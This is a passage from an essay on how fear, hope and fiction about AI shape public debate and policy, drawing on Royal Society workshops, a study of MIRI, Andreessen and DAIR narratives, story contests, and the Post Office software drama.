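Fear can be useful. At the Royal Society's workshops, some participants said that dread of nuclear power had helped its engineers build safety into their working culture early on. That claim rests on recollection, and engineers would have learned the same lesson from real accidents such as the 1957 fire at Windscale. Workshop participants also heard that too much hope can do damage. In 1954 the head of America's Atomic Energy Commission promised electricity "too cheap to meter", and critics were still quoting the promise decades later. Utopian stories about AI could likewise lead to wasted investment, and then to a loss of trust when the machines disappoint.

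Another objection is that stories of catastrophe narrow the choices governments consider. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three texts: a problem statement by MIRI, which expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity; the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"; and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute that concentrates on harm to marginalised communities. They argue that people who expect extinction demand centralised control, that enthusiasts for rapid progress reject regulation, and that some critics of present harms come to see reform as futile.

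In Oldenburg and Papyshev's account, catastrophe stories are one of three kinds of story that narrow the debate, and the optimists' story narrows it at least as much. They also note that Andreessen associates cautious people with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*, so even his manifesto against fear relies on these stories.

But the analysis covers one text from each of three groups, and none of those texts is fiction. A manifesto records what its authors want, and many manifestos have no effect on any government. A researcher could test whether such a story narrowed a government's choices by comparing the options in an early policy draft with those in the final version, which is possible for the European Parliament's 2017 resolution.

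### Commissioning better stories

The Royal Society concluded that controlling public stories about AI was "neither achievable nor desirable". It recommended a wider range of authors and characters and more public discussion. It also recommended using famous films to introduce a more accurate account of AI, as many AI researchers already do.

Other groups have tried to fill the gap. The Future of Life Institute has run worldbuilding contests for short stories set in a plausible and positive 2045 where humanity has averted its major crises. A 2026 academic conference on fairness in computing held a similar workshop. Vicsek and Pinter recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it would like and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. When researchers tried this with AI experts, they came up with the concept of "entangled AI", meaning AI closely bound up with well-being,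 nature and justice.

Advocates of new stories disagree about what the stories should contain. The scholars interviewed in 2020 wanted realism and everyday detail, even if the results were a little boring. Vicsek and Pinter want more ambitious utopias, because their students could already imagine improvements to everyday technology, such as a better vacuum cleaner. A realistic story about a hospital's scheduling software would help a reader who has never thought about shared failures, but not a student who can't picture a different society.

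No one seems to have published a test of whether the contest stories changed anyone's judgement of AI. The nearest evidence comes from the experiments with personalised scenarios, which weren't about AI and had mixed effects on policy views. Small readership is also a problem. If a prize-winning story had 5,000 readers and changed the minds of 20 percent, it would persuade 1,000 people, while a film that changed the minds of 1 percent of 10 million viewers would persuade 100,000.

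The response to a British television drama suggests that fiction about a mundane software fault can reach policymakers. In January 2024 ITV showed *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, about accounting software that made money appear to be missing from post office branches. The Post Office had trusted the software and prosecuted hundreds of innocent people who ran the branches. Within ten days of the first episode, the government promised a law to overturn the convictions, and Parliament passed it that May.

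The Post Office drama depicted real events, and the software involved wasn't AI. Courts had begun to quash convictions years earlier, and a public inquiry was already under way, so the drama probably affected the timing and scale of the remedy more than the verdict on the software. Still, its writer made the story gripping without a robot or an uprising, by following the people the Post Office refused to believe. A writer could treat a biased lending program the same way.
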